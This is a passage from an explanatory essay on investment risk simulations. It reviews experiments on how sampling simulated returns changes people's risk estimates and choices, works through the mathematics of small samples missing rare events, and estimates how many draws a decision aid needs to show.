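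The estimate for large losses is more worrying, because it was almost right before the simulation and about half the true figure afterwards. A typical set of 30 draws contains three such losses, or 10%, so unlucky draws do not explain the change. The students may have forgotten some of the bad years they drew or given them too little weight. The average individual error fell from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, probably because fewer students gave estimates that were far too high. Still, after the simulation many students underestimated the chance of a large loss, just before they moved into riskier products.

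Bradbury and colleagues point out that the students did not regret taking more risk. But the students rated their satisfaction after seeing the result of a single year. A loss of more than 20% occurs in only about one year in eleven, so only a few students saw the kind of loss most likely to cause regret.

Another group of 48 students drew returns first and read the description later. They did not take significantly more risk in their second choice, so choosing twice does not by itself make people take more risk. However, every group used the simulation at some point, so practice may explain some of the improvement in the probability estimates.

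### Later decisions and later experiments

The same researchers then followed investors for several weeks in *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2016). They randomly assigned 551 German adults to one of three presentations of a seven-year investment. One group read a description with a bar chart. A second saw 50 simulated final values, manually sampling at least the first 15. A third also saw how the investment rose and fell over time in each simulation.

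| | Description | Final values | Values along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share first put into the risky asset | 44% | 52% | 50% |
| Average estimate of the chance of a loss (true figure 17%) | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Average error of individual estimates | 22 points | 18 points | 15 points |

The simulations made people's estimates somewhat more accurate, but all three groups still thought a loss was far more likely than it was. The benefit was smaller than in the Zurich experiment, perhaps because the description was better.

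Participants then made 14 investment decisions, one a day, with each day standing for half a year, and saw how their investment had done before deciding again. Among the 384 who finished, those who had read the description gradually took more risk, and by the seventh decision they had almost caught up with the others. After the fourth decision, the difference between description and final values was only occasionally significant. A later version, *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (2017), concluded that simulations change how people see risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods.

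The difference faded because the other participants learned from their returns, not because people forgot the simulation. Those who had seen final values kept about as much in the risky asset as before. A simulation can therefore replace some early experience. The experiment could not show whether it also improves probability judgement lastingly, because participants estimated the probabilities only on the first day.

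Other researchers rebuilt Kaufmann's risk tool, with feedback from Kaufmann, and tested it in four experiments with a total of 3,804 people in Britain. In the first, people who used the tool invested 53% in a stock, and those who read a description invested 51%. The two groups also gave similar estimates of the chance of losing money over five years, 39% and 38%. The tool showed no benefit in the later experiments either, which had clearer instructions and higher payments. Participants made 20 decisions instead of one, but the tool made no difference even to the first decision.

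Those estimates of loss were also far too high. If quarterly returns were independent and normally distributed, the stock had about a 12% chance of a loss over five years, but a 39% chance in a single quarter. Participants had just made 20 quarterly decisions, so they may have reported how often they had seen a quarterly loss. A simulation of one quarter is a poor guide to the chance of a loss over five years, much as a graph of individual heights is a poor guide to average heights.

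Doctors also want to explain risks. Some researchers have shown patients a series of photos of people with and without a condition, in proportions that match the patient's risk. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a review that covered such slide shows, reached the conclusion in its title. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* is more hopeful about simulated experience, but warns that people's own experience can mislead them, especially about rare risks.

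### What short samples leave out

If an event has probability p, the chance that it never appears in k independent draws is

(1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an investment has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. Someone who draws ten simulated years has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of seeing no collapse.

| Draws | Chance of never seeing a 5% event | Chance of never seeing a 1% event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
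| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | practically 0 | 5% |

The other 40% of people who draw ten years see at least one collapse, so to them the investment seems to fail at least 10% of the time. The average across everyone's samples is still 5%, but no sample of ten can show that figure. Most people will therefore think the investment is safer than it is, and the rest will think it is more dangerous.

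People who choose when to stop sampling often stop early. Kaufmann's participants drew an average of 14.5 returns, and a sample of that size would miss a 5% event nearly half the time. Nellen and Lovett found that students looked at more photos when the share of fish was near the middle of the range, which is sensible because the standard error of a share is largest at 50%. Students looked at very few when every photo was of the same kind. But a long run without fish can also occur when fish are rare, so people may stop when they need to see more photos.

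Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) showed how small samples affect choices. They offered people a choice between an 80% chance of winning 4 and a certain win of 3. Among people who read these figures, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had to discover the outcomes by drawing from each option. Those who drew typically made about 15 draws across both options. With seven draws from the gamble, the losing outcome should appear 1.4 times on average, but 58% of people would see it once or not at all.

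Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People who choose from experience tend to give rare events less weight in their choices than people who read the probabilities. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found the gap throughout, though its size depended on the kind of choice. Small samples were the largest cause. In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) also examined the role of sample size.

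Longer samples do not remove the gap completely, because people can also forget what they drew or pay more attention to recent results. When someone has both a description and experience, the description may have little influence. As Bradbury and colleagues note, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) found that people tended to ignore it. In one of the Zurich experiments, however, 35% of participants changed their product after reading a description that followed the simulation, so they had not ignored it. Even so, a written warning gives weak protection to someone who has just drawn ten good years in a simulation.

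### The argument for small samples

Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) argue that people have good reason to draw small samples, because doing so saves effort and makes the difference between options look larger, which makes choosing easier.

Suppose one fund returns 8% a year on average and another returns 6%, each with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If returns follow a normal curve and someone draws n years from each fund, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of 18√(2/n). This gives:

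| Years drawn from each fund | Average apparent gap between the funds | Chance that the better fund looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.2 points | 57% |
| 20 | 4.8 points | 64% |
| 100 | 2.6 points | 78% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 96% |

With five years of returns from each fund, the apparent gap averages nine points, more than four times the true gap of two. The choice feels easy, but it is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Someone who believes in the law of small numbers will also assume the nine-point gap is real and may pay a high fee to invest in the fund that looks better.

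The argument about effort is stronger, but it supports small samples only when each observation takes effort to collect. For someone choosing between two sandwich shops, more visits may take more effort than a better choice is worth. A computer can simulate 500 years of outcomes in an instant, so a designer has little reason to stop at ten, except that users may lose interest.

Fiedler and Kareev (2006) argued instead that small samples can lead to better decisions if people act only on large differences. For example, an investor comparing two funds might choose one only if it seems at least 10 points better than the other. With five years of data from each, she picks the better fund 24% of the time and the worse one 15% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. With 100 years from each, she almost never acts, because the apparent gap is hardly ever that large. The small samples therefore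 give her a larger surplus of right choices over wrong ones.

This advantage comes from her 10-point rule. A sensible investor with 100 years of data would accept a smaller gap. If she picked the fund with the higher average, she would be right 78% of the time. The small sample helps only someone who does not adjust her standard to the amount of data, which is a form of sample size neglect.

Fiedler (2024), in *The (Sometimes Misguided) Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, adds that small samples can be more informative because of how people decide to stop sampling. They may stop as soon as the evidence is clear, so their smallest samples come from the easiest cases. Small samples can then accompany accurate judgements without causing the accuracy. People may also stop after a bad experience and never find out that it was unusual. Neither problem arises if a program fixes the number of draws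 in advance.

### How many draws an aid should show

*Communicating forecasts* recommends giving decision-makers simulations because people estimate frequencies well when feedback is plentiful and unbiased, though how much feedback they need depends on the question.

A program needs about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of including an event with a small probability p. That is 60 draws for an event with a 5% chance and 300 for one with a 1% chance. It needs more draws to show how common the event is. For a 5% event, the standard error of its observed share is 2.8 percentage points after 60 draws, 1.1 points after 400 and 0.5 points after 1,900.

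Nobody can remember 1,900 draws, and the Zurich students seem to have misjudged large losses after only 30. A practical design would let people make the first 15 or 20 draws by hand, then add the rest quickly while a graph and a running count record the results. Sampling should continue until the rarest outcome that matters has had a good chance to appear.

A designer could avoid sampling error by shuffling 100 outcomes, exactly five of them collapses, and showing each one once. Every user would then see the correct 5%. But this would recreate Rabin's urn, in which each collapse makes the next one less likely, so it could encourage the gambler's fallacy. It would also hide the variation between samples, which people need to see if the purpose is to correct the law of small numbers.

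For that purpose, the program has to show many samples of each size. In the hospital problem, each simulated day gives one sample from each hospital. After ten days, the smaller hospital has had more days above 60% boys in only 59% of simulations, the larger hospital has had more in 16%, and the two are tied in the rest. The smaller hospital is ahead in about 96% of simulations after 100 days and in more than 99.9% after a year. A student who stops after ten days could easily conclude that size makes no difference, or that the larger hospital has more such days. A few hundred samples of each size would prevent this, and a computer can draw them in seconds.
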